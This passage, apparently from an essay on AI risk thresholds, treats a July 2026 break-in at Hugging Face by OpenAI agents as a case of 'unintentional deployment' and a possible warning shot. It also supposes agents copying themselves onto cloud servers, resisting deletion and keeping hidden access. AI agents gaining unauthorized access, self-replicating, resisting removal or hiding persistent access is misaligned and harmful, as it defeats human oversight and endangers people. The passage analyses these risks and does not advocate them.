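The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is tiny on this scale. Even if it cost a hypothetical $100 million to investigate and repair, it would take 10,000 such incidents to reach $1 trillion. OpenAI also hadn't deployed the agents, but what happened is close to what Carlsmith calls "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the outside world.

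If the agents count as strategically aware, the break-in also fits his description of a warning shot, since they gained unauthorized access and people were able to stop them. OpenAI's response supports both sides, since the company missed earlier signs of trouble but later paused training.

An incident could cross the threshold if agents like these copied themselves onto cloud servers around the world and resisted deletion. If cloud companies had to shut down for three weeks to remove them, at a cost to customers of $50 billion a day, the damage would come to $1.05 trillion. If the agents instead kept secret access to those servers without disrupting anything, the cost would be close to zero, though people might be in much greater danger.
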